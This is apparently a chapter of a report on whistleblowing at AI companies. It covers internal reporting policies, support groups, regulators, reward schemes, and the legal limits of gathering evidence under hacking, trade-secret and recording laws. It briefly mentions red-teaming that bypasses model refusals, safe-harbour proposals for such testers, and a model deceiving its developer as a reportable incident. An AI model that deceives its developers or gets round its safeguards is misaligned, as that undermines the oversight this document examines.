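OpenAI's first policy was three pages long and appeared after the dispute over its exit agreements. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the 13-page replacement the most comprehensive at any frontier company. OpenAI promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. The policy has a separate category for AI safety, which includes breaches of the Preparedness Framework, so an employee who shared the Midas Project's view of GPT-5.3-Codex could have reported her concern under that category.

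The new policy at least partly met 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. It does not promise the monthly updates or the quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, and it offers no way to appeal. It also leaves unclear how independent the compliance team is from the company's lawyers and executives. OpenAI may do better in practice, but an employee deciding whether to trust the hotline has little information beyond the policy itself.

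Anthropic's policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside hotline service. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, or to the company's president if they concern him. The officer hears complaints about a policy he is responsible for, which is awkward however fair he is. The channel appears to be open to research partners and outside evaluators, whom SB 53 leaves out. Anthropic has also promised internal and external reviews of compliance with the policy.

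A channel for reporting breaches of a safety framework covers only the commitments in that framework. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development, so its staff can no longer report a failure to pause as a breach. AIWI also points out that a company's internal policy creates no enforceable rights unless its terms grant them.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave all eight companies zero for training, for independent certification of their systems and for tracking results such as retaliation. A zero may mean that a company did nothing in that area, or that it had not told the assessors what it did. Anthropic, for example, had described some of its protections only in a survey response, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

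Reporting internally also carries the greatest risk of retaliation. AIWI cites a figure that 95 percent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had reported internally first. Much of this is because so many people start there. If three-quarters of all whistleblowers did, they were about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight outside ((95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25) ≈ 6.3). This estimate is rough because the three-quarters figure covers only people who won awards. Part of the difference is also because a company can't punish someone it doesn't know has reported it.

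Some staff don't know about the channels or don't trust them. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and found that many did not understand their company's system. One former insider said managers would automatically learn who had taken the training on it. The campaign page does not say how many people were interviewed, so it is unclear how common this distrust is. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company, which AIWI would not name, answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

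The board is the obvious place to go when the chief executive is part of the problem. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman after senior colleagues had complained to it about his honesty. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The directors had the legal power to act on the complaints but could not make their decision last. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends that boards oversee the reporting channel, independently of executives and company lawyers, and that staff be able to report to the board directly. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, made up of board members, may review safety reports under the 2026 policy, but AIWI found no way for an unhappy employee to take her case to the committee herself.

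### Lawyers, support groups and grants

AIWI advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before they report anything serious, even internally. Legal privilege normally prevents a court from making a lawyer reveal what a client said in confidence. AIWI's *Contact Hub*, a directory of support groups, warns that conversations with AIWI are not privileged, so people who ask for a referral should leave out the details of their concern.

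The directory sorts groups by subject, country and fees. Whistleblower Aid, which represented the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, takes about half its cases from the technology industry. The Signals Network helps with legal costs, safe housing and dealing with the press, and handled about 40 cases in a recent year. Protect advises on about 3,000 cases a year in the United Kingdom, and Whistleblower-Netzwerk gives free legal advice in Germany. Most of these groups have no AI specialists, so AIWI offers to supply experts.

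Psst.org, unusually, tries to match workers who have related concerns. A worker stores a written account of her concern in an encrypted "Safe", and the group looks for similar accounts. If three people on different teams have each seen part of the same problem, they can come forward together, with better evidence and less risk that the company will single one of them out. Matching fails if nobody else has used the Safe, which is likely at a small laboratory. AIWI notes that Psst.org has experience with concerns about conduct that may be legal, which makes it better suited to AI than a group that looks only for offences.

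Retaliation cases commonly cost $20,000 to $200,000 in legal fees, according to AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*. The page lists three funds, which decide case by case whom to help. LASST pays only legal costs, and only in American cases about AI safety. Psst.org and the Signals Network can also pay for counselling, security and living expenses during a case. These grants would let the dismissed engineer in the earlier example hire a lawyer, but they would not replace her $2 million in unvested shares. None of the funds is meant to support disclosing information obtained illegally, for instance by hacking.

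Third Opinion, another AIWI service, is for people who are not sure they have anything to report. An insider connects through Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from, and asks a question that contains no confidential information. The insider and AIWI choose independent experts to answer it. In AIWI's example, Tom notices that his laboratory does not publish its test results and asks whether a laboratory should. Once the insider is satisfied, the service can put them in touch with a group to which they can safely say more. It deletes the conversation after 21 days without activity.

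The weakness of this method is that a general question won't get Ruth specific advice. An expert could tell her whether companies normally release a model that has failed a test on biological weapons, but not whether her company had designed the test badly. The more detail she adds to get a useful answer, the more easily her employer could recognise her if the question leaked.

### Regulators, legislators and journalists

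Unlike a support group or newspaper, a regulator can usually demand documents. But it needs a law to enforce and enough staff to read the reports it receives. According to Beri and Baker, the SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. Critics say the office that sorts the tips has only 30 to 50 staff, which would mean roughly 500 to 800 tips each. The two totals do not give a success rate, because most tips are unhelpful and many awards relate to tips from earlier years, but they suggest that a clear, well-documented report has a much better chance of being read closely.

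An office that receives reports about AI also needs people who can tell a dangerous test result from a harmless one. Ganz and Koch recommend that agencies have this expertise, acknowledge reports by a fixed deadline, and publish anonymised figures on the outcomes of those reports. SB 53 requires the company to update a whistleblower, but it does not require California's attorney general to do so. From 2027, his office must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the reports it has reviewed.

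Legislators can take up a danger that breaks no law, which is where regulators are weakest. New York law protects reports to legislators, and the federal bill would too, but a Californian employee who writes to a state senator with no inquiry under way has a weaker claim to protection. After the Right to Warn letter, five US senators demanded information from Altman about OpenAI's safety work, and William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who had signed the letter, testified before a Senate committee. OpenAI had already released former staff from their non-disparagement agreements in May 2024, before the letter or a complaint to the SEC became public. AIWI is therefore too generous in crediting the letter and the complaint, along with Kokotajlo's disclosures, with making OpenAI drop the agreements.

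Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, found that Copilot Designer, the company's image generator, produced harmful pictures from innocent requests. When raising this internally did not settle it, he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, and to members of Congress, and the story reached the press. Microsoft then blocked some requests and strengthened its filters. According to AIWI's page on grants, last updated in November 2025, he still worked there. His evidence was unusually easy to check, because anyone could type the same requests into the product. A reporter or senator could not check an employee's concerns about an unreleased model this way.

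Most whistleblowers treat the press as a last resort. The journalist who wrote the Transformer article, and who had covered Edward Snowden's disclosures, found that almost all his whistleblower sources had first tried an official channel without success. Going public safely is also becoming harder. Mark MacGann, who exposed Uber's lobbying, told a webinar organised by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that companies now watch staff too closely for anyone to carry out suitcases of files as he did.

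Haugen gave the same Facebook documents to the SEC, Congress and the Wall Street Journal. Reporting to officials gave her a legal position that publication alone would not have, and the newspaper coverage made it hard for them to ignore her. International guidelines recommend protecting disclosures to the public in grave cases. Ganz and Koch do not recommend that American lawmakers do so, because no American law has. They are judging what might pass, and their approach would leave employees without protection for going public after a regulator has failed to act.

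### Complaints from the public

People who are not insiders can complain to an authority. Suppose Ruth is again a retired statistician who has found that a promised test is missing from a system card. Article 85 of the EU's AI Act gives anyone the right to complain about a breach of the Act, and the AI Office has an online tool for complaints about the AI systems it supervises itself. The European Commission asks for a name, contact details, the country where the incident occurred and a detailed description. If Ruth used the tool, she would receive a reference number, and the AI Office could pass the matter to a national authority with her consent.

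Ruth could use this tool to complain that a developer's own chatbot hides that it is a machine, but not to report the missing test, because the tool excludes Articles 53 to 55. Those articles contain the duties of companies that make general-purpose models, including the duty to evaluate the most advanced ones and reduce their risks.

A separate channel for complaints about those duties opened in the summer of 2026. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) limits it to companies that build their own AI systems on someone else's model. A firm that makes hospital software with a frontier model could complain about the model's developer if it explained why it qualified, gave reasons for the complaint and signed the form. But the firm needs that developer's goodwill to keep its product running. Insiders can report the same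 breaches through the whistleblower tool. Ruth can only write to the AI Office informally or persuade someone who qualifies to make a report.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a mechanism through which developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents. A report must include the date, a short description, and the reasons the event qualifies, and must state whether it involved a model the company was using internally. The Office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's. The Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Members of the public can check the Office's website to see whether it is accepting their reports.

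Most events that outsiders notice will not qualify as critical safety incidents. Three of the four kinds require actual harm, and outsiders can seldom observe the fourth, a model deceiving its developer. A missing test is not an incident. Even Hugging Face, which observed the July intrusion on its own servers, would have struggled to fit it into one of the four kinds.

Ruth's best route is therefore the California attorney general, who accepts complaints from anyone and is the only one who can sue for SB 53's fines. She can attach the same dated copies that support her blog post. She may never learn the outcome, as with the Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex. Attorneys general in other states can act under their own consumer protection laws. Attorney general offices often forward a complaint to the company and ask it to respond.

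Companies also take some reports directly from outsiders. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists a form for security flaws, payments for people who find certain weaknesses, and an email address for users who discover ways around the safeguards. These are better suited to a security researcher reporting a reproducible flaw than to someone accusing the company of misconduct.

A complaint gives less protection than a whistleblower's report because most whistleblower laws protect people by limiting what their employers may do. Ruth has no job to get back and no lost pay to claim, so she also needs less protection, as long as her evidence is public. If she attaches an internal page that someone posted to her, the Directive does not protect her against trade secret claims, because she did not learn of the breach through her work. Whatever her evidence, she gives up her anonymity in both of the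 AI Office's complaint channels and, unlike a whistleblower, has no right under the Directive to feedback within three months. An employee who fills in the public form by mistake reveals her name, and may have to argue that the form counts as an official reporting channel.

### Evidence on hotlines and cash rewards

In the largest study of internal hotlines, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch examined nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 American public companies. Companies whose staff reported more had fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. An increase of one standard deviation in reports went with about 7 percent fewer pending lawsuits and about 20 percent less paid in settlements over three years. More reports may be a good sign, since staff who distrust a hotline do not use it. But the study was observational, and well-run companies may have both trusting staff and fewer lawsuits. The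 study also did not measure any harm resembling an AI system escaping control.

Surveys also suggest that people uncover more fraud than formal checks do. According to figures Ganz and Koch cite, whistleblowers expose 40 percent of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5 percent for internal audits. Such figures include only detected fraud.

The best-known evidence on cash rewards comes from health care. Under the False Claims Act, an American who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where rewards are common because the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so rewards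 may not explain the whole gap. The rewards did not make reporting safe, as 82 percent of the named employees in the study said they had been dismissed, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

Rewards can also deter fraud that nobody reports. Jetson Leder-Luis examined whistleblower lawsuits over four kinds of fraud against Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for older people. The government recovered $1.9 billion, and he estimated that the lawsuits saved a further $18.9 billion over five years because providers stopped making similar claims.

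Beri and Baker found a possible financial motive in 27 percent of their 30 cases and a moral one in at least 87 percent. This is weak evidence on whether rewards work, because only four of the cases involved a legal process that could have paid the whistleblower. Rewards might also weaken moral motives by making a report look like a business transaction. Beri and Baker say the experiments on this conflict, but conclude that rewards probably do more good than harm.

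### Rewards where no fine is due

Beri and Baker want whistleblowers at AI companies to receive a share of the fine, probably larger than the SEC's 10 to 30 percent because AI staff have more to lose. The share must stay below 100 percent, or a company and an employee could break the law together, collect the reward and split the profit.

Paying whistleblowers a share of the fine would not work in California because the fines are too small. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so a 30 percent share would be at most $300,000. Ganz and Koch put the median pay of engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in shares, based on figures reported by staff. The reward would replace less than seven months' pay. The EU can fine makers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, so even a small share could be worth millions, but the AI Office pays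 no rewards.

Larger fines would not help an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law, because there would be no fine from which to pay a reward. Many of the warnings in 2026 concerned such dangers. Rewards based on fines would also encourage staff to report offences that are easy to prove, such as false statements to investors, rather than the dangers that worry them most.

Timing is another problem. Fines for fraud usually grow with the money taken, so a whistleblower may get a larger award by waiting, though the SEC can reduce it for unreasonable delay. For a catastrophic risk, the most valuable report comes before any harm, when there may be nothing to fine. If the company then fixes the model and no disaster follows, there may be no evidence that the warning was needed.

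A government could instead pay a fixed sum for a report that experts judge to have reduced a serious danger. Someone would then have to put a value on a disaster that did not happen, and staff would have a reason to exaggerate. Beri and Baker argue that false tips do little harm as long as they rarely succeed. That holds where an investigator can check a tip against bank records, but it is less reassuring where specialists' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of ten.

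Compensating whistleblowers for their losses avoids most of these difficulties. A fund could replace the salary and shares of an employee whose company dismissed her for an honest and reasonable report, whether or not anyone had broken a law. She would gain nothing by exaggerating, and she would not have to wait for harm to occur. The fund would still have to determine why the company dismissed her, which is what makes retaliation cases slow and expensive. It would also need a lot of money, since one senior researcher's shares can be worth more than the legal costs of ten ordinary retaliation cases.

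## When gathering evidence breaks the law

A compensation fund would also need a rule for employees who broke the law to get their evidence. Most whistleblower statutes do not change the criminal law, so an employee could still be prosecuted for how they obtained information even if the law protects its disclosure.

Suppose Ruth Tierney works on safety at a California company and sees a failed test on a dashboard she uses every day. She obtained the result lawfully whether she reports it to the attorney general, which is protected, or sends it to a newspaper, which is not. If she instead finds it by logging in with a colleague's password and reports it to the attorney general, the company still may not punish her for the report, but it may dismiss her for using the password, and a prosecutor may charge her. SB 53 would make the company prove that it would have dismissed her even if she had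 not made the report, which is much easier when she has broken into an account.

### Computer access after Van Buren

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American hacking law, makes it a crime to obtain information by entering a computer without authorisation or by exceeding the access one has. It covers practically every computer connected to the internet, and sentences can reach ten years. A company that suffers losses can also sue.

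For years, courts disagreed about whether someone with permission to use a computer broke federal hacking law by using it for a forbidden purpose. The US Supreme Court settled most of the argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a licence plate for about $5,000 in an FBI sting. His login was valid, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him, and the Court reversed the conviction.

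The majority adopted a "gates-up-or-down" test, under which liability depends on whether a person can enter a system, or a part of it, and her reasons for entering are irrelevant. An employee who may open one folder does not commit this crime by opening it to help a rival firm, but she does if she gets into another folder that is closed to her. The majority worried that otherwise anyone who read the news on a work computer against company policy would be a criminal.

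If Ruth's own login opens the dashboard, she therefore commits no federal hacking crime by looking at it, even if she looks only to collect evidence. But the Court left open, in a footnote, whether a gate has to be technical, like a password, or can be a written rule. An employee who opens an unlocked folder that her contract forbids her to open therefore cannot be sure whether she is committing that crime.

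State law may be stricter than federal law. California's Penal Code makes it a crime to knowingly access a computer and take or copy data from it without permission. A federal appeals court held in United States v. Christensen (2015) that this offence does not require unauthorised access. The law exempts acts within the scope of a person's job, but copying files for a reporter is unlikely to count. Van Buren therefore protects staff at California's AI companies less than its facts suggest.

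### Terms of service and prosecutors' discretion

Terms of service are a contract between a website and its users. A user who breaks them can lose her account or be sued, but she has not normally committed a crime. In 2008, an American jury convicted Lori Drew under the hacking law because she had broken MySpace's terms by using a fake account, which she used to bully a teenager who later killed herself. A judge overturned the verdict the following year because it "criminalizes what would be a breach of contract", according to Reason's *Supreme Court Places Limits on What Actions Violate Federal Hacking Law*.

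The U.S. Department of Justice made a similar commitment in its May 2022 announcement, *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*. It told federal prosecutors that using a pseudonym on a site that bans them, or breaking a restriction in its terms, is not enough for a charge. It also told them for the first time not to charge good-faith security research, which means testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to make that kind of product or service safer. Someone who finds a flaw and uses it to extort the owner does not qualify.

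The policy leaves several gaps. It allows charges over a contract that completely forbids a person to open certain files, a situation the Supreme Court left unresolved. It does not bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. The policy does not change the law itself, as the lawyer Cathy Gellis told Bradbury (2022) in *Hacking the CFAA*, so a later administration can withdraw it. It is also limited to security flaws. A tester who gets a chatbot to give a depressed teenager dangerous advice has found something important, but a prosecutor could say that it was not a security flaw.

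### The United Kingdom and other countries

Raywood's *Computer Misuse Act Conundrums* explains that under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by making a computer do anything in order to gain access they know is unauthorised. The maximum sentence for the basic offence is two years. The Act has no defence for good intentions, and it covers more conduct by insiders than US law does after *Van Buren*. British courts have convicted police officers who looked people up on police databases for private reasons, which is roughly what the officer in *Van Buren* did.

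Raywood mentions the conviction of Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant who donated to a tsunami appeal at the end of 2004 and began to suspect that the website was a fraud. He briefly checked the site, which turned out to be genuine. The judge convicted him with regret, and he paid a fine. An American prosecutor following the 2022 policy should not charge him on those facts.

In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, the UK security minister, promised a defence for researchers who find and report flaws responsibly (Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025)). The following May, sources described a much narrower plan to The Record (*UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*). The defence would cover only scanning of internet-connected systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, so they could not confirm that it was real. Only British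 nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify, and about 300 of the nearly 70,000 people who work in the field have that accreditation.

The government was reportedly worried that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. That could happen, because a hacker can always claim to have been testing security. But industry representatives told The Record that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States are less restrictive and have reported no trouble convicting hackers. Portugal adopted a broader defence in 2025 that depends on conduct rather than credentials, so it can protect unaccredited volunteers but not extortionists. According to Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026), researchers there must act only to find flaws, report them immediately, do no damage, and delete any data within ten days of the repair.

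Comparisons between countries need some care. The campaigners quoted in Computer Weekly list Germany among the countries that already protect researchers, but *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink et al., 2026), a white paper from the German society for computer science, still called for changes to the country's hacking laws in August 2026.

### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

The NYU Ad Observatory is a hard case because Facebook had a serious argument for stopping it even though nobody broke into anything. In 2020, New York University researchers Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy offered volunteers a browser extension to study how political advertisers chose their audiences on Facebook. The extension sent the researchers copies of the ads Facebook showed each volunteer, along with its explanations of why the volunteer was seeing them. The researchers found political ads that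 Facebook had failed to label as political.

Facebook's terms forbid automated collection of data without permission. In October 2020 the company told the researchers by letter to stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts. Facebook argued that the extension also collected information about people who had not agreed to take part, and said that disabling the accounts was in line with a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The researchers replied that these people were advertisers, whose names were already public. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension's code and recommended it. The FTC official in charge of consumer protection then wrote to Facebook that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

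The project's legality under the hacking law is less certain than its supporters assumed. The volunteers were using their own accounts to see pages that Facebook had chosen to show them, so their access was authorized under the Van Buren test. However, in Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company broke the hacking law by continuing to use Facebook through its customers' accounts, with their consent, after Facebook had told it to stop. Edelson and McCoy could answer that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers, while their extension copied what was already on a volunteer's screen. Their argument seems stronger, but no court ruled on it because Facebook never sued.

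Facebook didn't need to sue, since it could close the accounts without asking a court. An AI company could likewise close the accounts of people who organise a project to collect chatbot answers from volunteers and check whether a model treats some people worse than others. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to let qualifying researchers collect public data, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing them. The Act covers platforms and search engines, so it does not give researchers a general right to test AI models.

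### A safe harbour for independent testers

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, proposed that AI companies bind themselves in advance not to punish good-faith testers. They found that the leading companies' terms prohibited much of the research that had exposed flaws in AI models, such as work on bypassing refusals. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts because of public-interest research. The evidence about how often this deters people is weaker, because it comes from informal conversations among the researchers and their colleagues, and they acknowledge that it leaves out anyone who was too worried to start.

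The proposal combines a legal safe harbour with a technical one. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue a tester who follows its published rules, waive the terms of service that forbid her work, and treat her access as authorised under the hacking law. Under the technical safe harbour, the company would try not to suspend people doing this research, and would explain its decisions, hear appeals and restore accounts it had suspended wrongly. In return, testers would report flaws promptly, keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and stop at once if they came across other people's data.

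Critics object that anyone caught asking a model for bomb instructions would claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection would depend on what the person did, judged afterwards. Someone who kept the instructions for herself and reported nothing would lose protection for breaking the rules. This defence of the legal safe harbour is convincing because a lawsuit always comes after the conduct, which gives the company time to examine the evidence.

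It works less well for the technical one. A company has to decide within minutes whether to cut off a user who is collecting instructions for a weapon, and an appeal cannot take back the instructions she already has. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or nonprofits approve researchers beforehand and take responsibility for any misuse. That would solve most of the problem but exclude people like Ruth, who is retired and belongs to no institution. A reasonable compromise would let anyone test for ordinary faults and require approval for the few subjects, such as biological weapons, where a successful test is itself dangerous.

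A company's promise to testers cannot protect them from prosecution, and some tests, such as getting an image generator to produce sexual pictures of children, are crimes even if the company approves. The promise also offers little protection if the company alone decides who acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic did in 2024.

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal, although Longpre and colleagues thought its scope was still unclear. Since then, companies have mostly added programmes that pay testers they select. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to bypass GPT-5's safeguards on a set of biology questions, and Anthropic ran a similar programme. OpenAI's participants had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Such programmes help companies find and fix flaws, but testers who have promised secrecy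 cannot tell the public about flaws that a company leaves unfixed.

### Trade secrets

Someone who never accessed a system without permission may still possess a trade secret. Test results, training methods and security plans can all qualify. The owner can sue a person who takes or reveals trade secrets, and taking them for somebody's commercial benefit is a federal crime in the United States.

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person is not liable under any federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if she does so solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. The immunity also covers disclosing a secret in a court filing made under seal. Employers have to mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements. If an employer leaves it out, it cannot recover extra damages or its legal fees from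 an employee who was not given notice.

The immunity requires a suspected breach of law, so it may not protect someone who reports a danger that is legal. It does not cover disclosures to journalists or outside safety organisations. A person also remains liable for other offences, such as unlawful access to material, which the Act gives as an example. If Ruth used a colleague's password, she could not be sued over the trade secret she gave to the attorney general, but she could still face a hacking charge.

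The immunity also does not necessarily end a lawsuit at the start. In Unum Group v. Loftus (2016), an insurance company employee took boxes of documents from the office and gave them to his lawyer. He claimed the immunity, but the judge let the case continue because it was not yet clear whether he had taken the documents only to report wrongdoing. The judge also ordered him to hand them over.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive, also from 2016, has a broader exception. It covers a person who reveals "misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity" to protect the general public interest, and it applies to acquiring the secret as well as disclosing it. It doesn't limit who can receive the secret, so it can cover disclosure to a reporter. A court has to examine the person's purpose, which gives the company a reason to attack her motives. The test in German law is whether the disclosure was suited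 to protecting the public interest, which avoids some of that problem. None of these exceptions excuses a computer crime.

Outsiders do have some legal protection. If an unknown employee mails an internal page to Ruth, the retired statistician, she can rely on the European exception if she publishes it to expose wrongdoing. In the United States she would depend mainly on the First Amendment. In Bartnicki v. Vopper (2001), the Supreme Court held that a radio host could broadcast an illegally recorded telephone call about a public matter because he had played no part in the recording. The Court expressly left open whether this also applies to trade secrets.

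### Frances Haugen's documents

Frances Haugen, a product manager who worked on election misinformation at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research before she left in May 2021. Her lawyers filed complaints with the SEC alleging that Facebook had misled investors, and she gave documents to Congress and the Wall Street Journal. In some of the documents, Facebook's own researchers reported that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies.

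Frances Haugen's account could open the documents, which were on an internal network open to many staff, so the case for a federal hacking charge was weak. California's broader computer law was a greater risk. Her confidentiality agreement could not stop her from taking evidence of securities fraud to the SEC, and the trade secret immunity covered what she gave in confidence to officials and her lawyers. Neither protection covered the documents she gave to The Wall Street Journal, so Facebook could have sued her for breach of contract, and perhaps over trade secrets too.

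Facebook is not known to have sued Frances Haugen over the internal documents she disclosed. Before she testified, a Facebook executive told senators that the company would not retaliate against her for speaking to them. Suing her would also have put more of the documents before a court and made the company look vindictive. Companies may show less restraint toward employees whose cases get less publicity.

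The number of documents taken also matters. Mary Cafasso copied almost eleven gigabytes of files from her employer, the defence contractor General Dynamics C4 Systems, and said she needed them to prove fraud against the government. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld a judgment against her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. The judges were willing to consider an exception for documents that a whistleblower reasonably needs, but Cafasso had taken far more than she could justify. An employee of an AI company who takes one test report and the email discussing it is in a much stronger position than one who copies the whole project folder.

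### From public filings to model weights

The table ranks six ways of getting information by how likely each is to be a crime if the person acts without the company's permission.

| Act | Usual legal position | Reason | Where the answer varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading public filings | Lawful | Someone published them for anyone to read | Hardly anywhere |
| Scraping public web pages | Usually no crime, but may breach a contract | There is no gate to pass | The EU restricts collecting personal data and copying databases |
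| Recording a colleague | Lawful or criminal, depending on the place | She has not agreed to it, though the person recording takes part in the conversation | New York requires one person's consent, California and Germany everybody's |
| Copying files that one's login opens | Breach of contract, sometimes a crime | Permission to read a file is not permission to take it away | Federal law is narrower than California's or the UK's |
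| Entering a building | Usually a crime | The owner has a right to keep people out | In England trespass alone is generally a civil wrong, but entering to steal is burglary |
| Taking model weights | Crime | They are the company's most valuable secret, and a thief could misuse the model | The offence differs more than the result |

Scraping a website can breach a contract even when it is not a crime. The data company hiQ collected public profiles from LinkedIn, and a federal appeals court held in 2022 that this probably did not break the hacking law, because anyone could see the profiles. LinkedIn still won its claim that hiQ had breached its user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000.

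Of the ways to gather evidence, recording varies most in legality from place to place. In Germany, secretly recording a private conversation can lead to three years in prison, while in New York an employee may lawfully record her own meeting with a manager. A Berlin employee who records such a meeting may face a more serious charge than a New York colleague who copies the minutes. California's recording offence covers conversations that people reasonably expect nobody to record, so it would not normally apply to a public speech.

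An employee who copies files has generally done something less serious than an outsider who enters a building, because the employer let the employee in. But an employee who copies the security plans for a company's data centre has done something much more serious than an outsider who walks into its lobby and leaves when asked.

Taking model weights comes last because it combines several offences and is almost impossible to justify as evidence gathering. A test report can show that a company lied about a model, and an investigator who needs the model itself can demand access to it. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken documents about Google's AI computing systems while involved with technology companies in China. An employee who took weights to warn the public would lack his commercial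 motive, which might defeat the federal trade secret charge, but hacking and state charges would remain. In England copying information is not theft, so prosecutors would probably use the Computer Misuse Act.

### The FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania

On 8 March 1971 eight people calling themselves the Citizens' Commission to Investigate the FBI broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took more than a thousand documents. They sent copies to members of Congress and reporters, and the Washington Post published a story although the Attorney General had asked it not to. The files showed that the FBI was watching Black student groups and opponents of the Vietnam War. One memo recommended more interviews with dissenters to make them believe there was an FBI agent behind every mailbox.

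Another document bore the unexplained word COINTELPRO. Carl Stern, a television reporter, sued for records explaining it and learned that it was a secret programme to disrupt political groups. A Senate investigation later found that the FBI had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as an invitation to kill himself. Congress then set up permanent committees to oversee the intelligence agencies. The FBI never caught the burglars, and most of them came forward only in 2014.

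The burglary was a crime that many people now think was right, which makes it the strongest objection to telling outside monitors to stay within the law. The burglars had good reason to think lawful methods would fail. J. Edgar Hoover had run the FBI for almost half a century, Congress barely supervised it, and officials were unlikely to be sympathetic to a complaint about it. If the burglars had obeyed the law, the surveillance might have continued for years.

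But the burglars could not know what they would find. They might have taken only files on ordinary criminal cases, and exposed informants or victims. Fifteen months later, another group broke into the Democratic Party's offices at the Watergate building, and some of them said they had been looking for evidence of illegal money from Cuba. A law that excused burglars who sincerely believed they were exposing wrongdoing might have excused them too. A law that excused only burglars who found evidence of wrongdoing would reward luck and encourage more break-ins.

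The public can benefit from stolen evidence even if the theft remains illegal. American courts generally let the government use documents that private people stole, provided officials had no part in the theft. Prosecutors can decline to charge a burglar, and a judge can give a light sentence. They make these decisions after the documents are public, when they can judge whether the burglary did any good. But someone in the position of the Media burglars has to risk prison without knowing how others will judge her. The Media burglars accepted that risk, but they acted in secret, so their burglary was not civil disobedience in the usual sense.

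The case for breaking into an AI company is weaker than the Media burglars' case was. Insiders can now report to a state attorney general who can demand documents and sue, as California's has done, though that route is slow and leaves many dangers uncovered. The stolen material would also be more dangerous. The Media files were paper records of what the FBI had done, and publishing them did not help anyone make a weapon. A drive taken from an AI laboratory might hold the suppressed result of testing a model on biological weapons, or the answers the model gave during the test, and the burglar would have to open the files to find out which.

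## Protest, civil disobedience and threats

Most people who protest against AI companies take no documents and break no law. Lawful protest is public expression that follows the rules on where and how people may gather, which in American cities usually means staying on a pavement or in a park and not blocking anyone's way. Civil disobedience is openly breaking the law to change a law or policy. Harassment is repeated conduct, directed at a particular person, that would cause a reasonable person serious distress and has no legitimate purpose. A threat is a statement that conveys a serious intention to commit violence against someone. In Counterman v. Colorado (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show at least that the speaker consciously ignored a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence.

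The message alone rarely determines whether a protest is lawful, harassing or threatening. A placard reading "Shut down OpenAI" is lawful on the pavement, but following one engineer home with it every evening is harassment. Adding "or we will burn it down" would make the placard a threat, unless readers would plainly take the words as exaggeration.

### Rawls and Delmas

The standard philosophical account of civil disobedience, from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), describes it as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change a law or government policy. In this account, protesters appeal to principles of justice that the rest of society already shares, and they accept the legal penalty to show respect for the legal system as a whole. They may break a law other than the one they object to, for example by blocking a road to protest against a war.

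Rawls was writing about societies that are already nearly just. He thought that civil disobedience in such societies should normally respond to a clear and serious injustice, such as the denial of equal liberties, and only after good-faith appeals to the majority had failed. He added that if many groups had equally good reasons to disobey at once, they might have to coordinate so that the law did not break down.

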